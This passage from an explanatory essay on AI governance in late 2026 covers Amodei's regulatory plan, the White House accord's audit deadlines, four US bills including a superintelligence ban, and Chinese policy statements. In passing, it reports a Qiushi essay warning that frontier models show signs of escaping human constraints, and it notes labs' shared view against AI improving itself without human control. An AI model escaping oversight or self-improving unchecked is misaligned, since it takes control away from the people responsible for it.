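David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of similar motives before, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The plan does favour large labs in one respect, because they can afford audits and government testing more easily than newcomers.

Amodei had acknowledged in September that his company's support for regulation led people to accuse it of trying to control the rules. The contents of his plan are evidence against that. Mowshowitz quoted Amodei's view that following an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to control regulation would more naturally ask for a single federal rulebook and protection from liability.

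The waiting period would restrict the labs with the strongest models and give others time to catch up, so it is also hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors. Sacks's accusation is stronger against the power to block models, which favours labs with good contacts in Washington. Congress could reduce that danger by applying the rules only to companies at the frontier and making officials publish their reasons.

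### Voluntary commitments and bills in Washington

The US government had so far preferred voluntary measures. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explained that an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

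On 3 December the White House set dates for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Altman hoped that discussing perplexity would help the labs keep their promise under the accord to develop safety standards. Auditors could check perplexity scores, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the commitments remain voluntary. The commitments also concern how carefully companies work, so a lab could meet both deadlines without slowing down.

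Congress was considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In these respects they are closer to Amodei's outline than to OpenAI's June blueprint. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further.

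| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
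| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority the power that OpenAI described in June, though only within the United States. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

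None of the four proposals had become law by early December. Casar had begun to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The narrower ban might attract more support, since both OpenAI and Anthropic say nobody should yet let AI improve itself without human control. Legislators would still have to define when ordinary AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement, and Amodei described the two as ends of a broad spectrum.

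### Statements from Beijing

Chinese officials were also talking more openly about controlling AI. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could in principle cover training as well as release.

Later that month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

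The essay in a party journal weakens the argument that a slowdown is pointless because Beijing does not take the danger seriously. If both governments feared the outcome of the race, they could also accept less reliable verification. However, the essay is not a government commitment, and neither statement is reported to limit how fast Chinese labs may develop AI.

### Whether any world body could slow AI

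The United Nations' panel and dialogue, the network of safety institutes and the organisation that China launched in July had no power to slow AI development. Altman's proposed forum had not been created. The group of about 20 countries acting without the United States or China could do little to slow frontier training.

The closest thing to an agreement between the two leading countries, the United States and China, is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei praised the White House for setting it up and encouraging further cooperation. The hotline does not let either government inspect the other's labs, and neither has publicly offered to slow its own development if the other does the same. President Trump opposes global standards, so Washington is unlikely to make such an offer soon.
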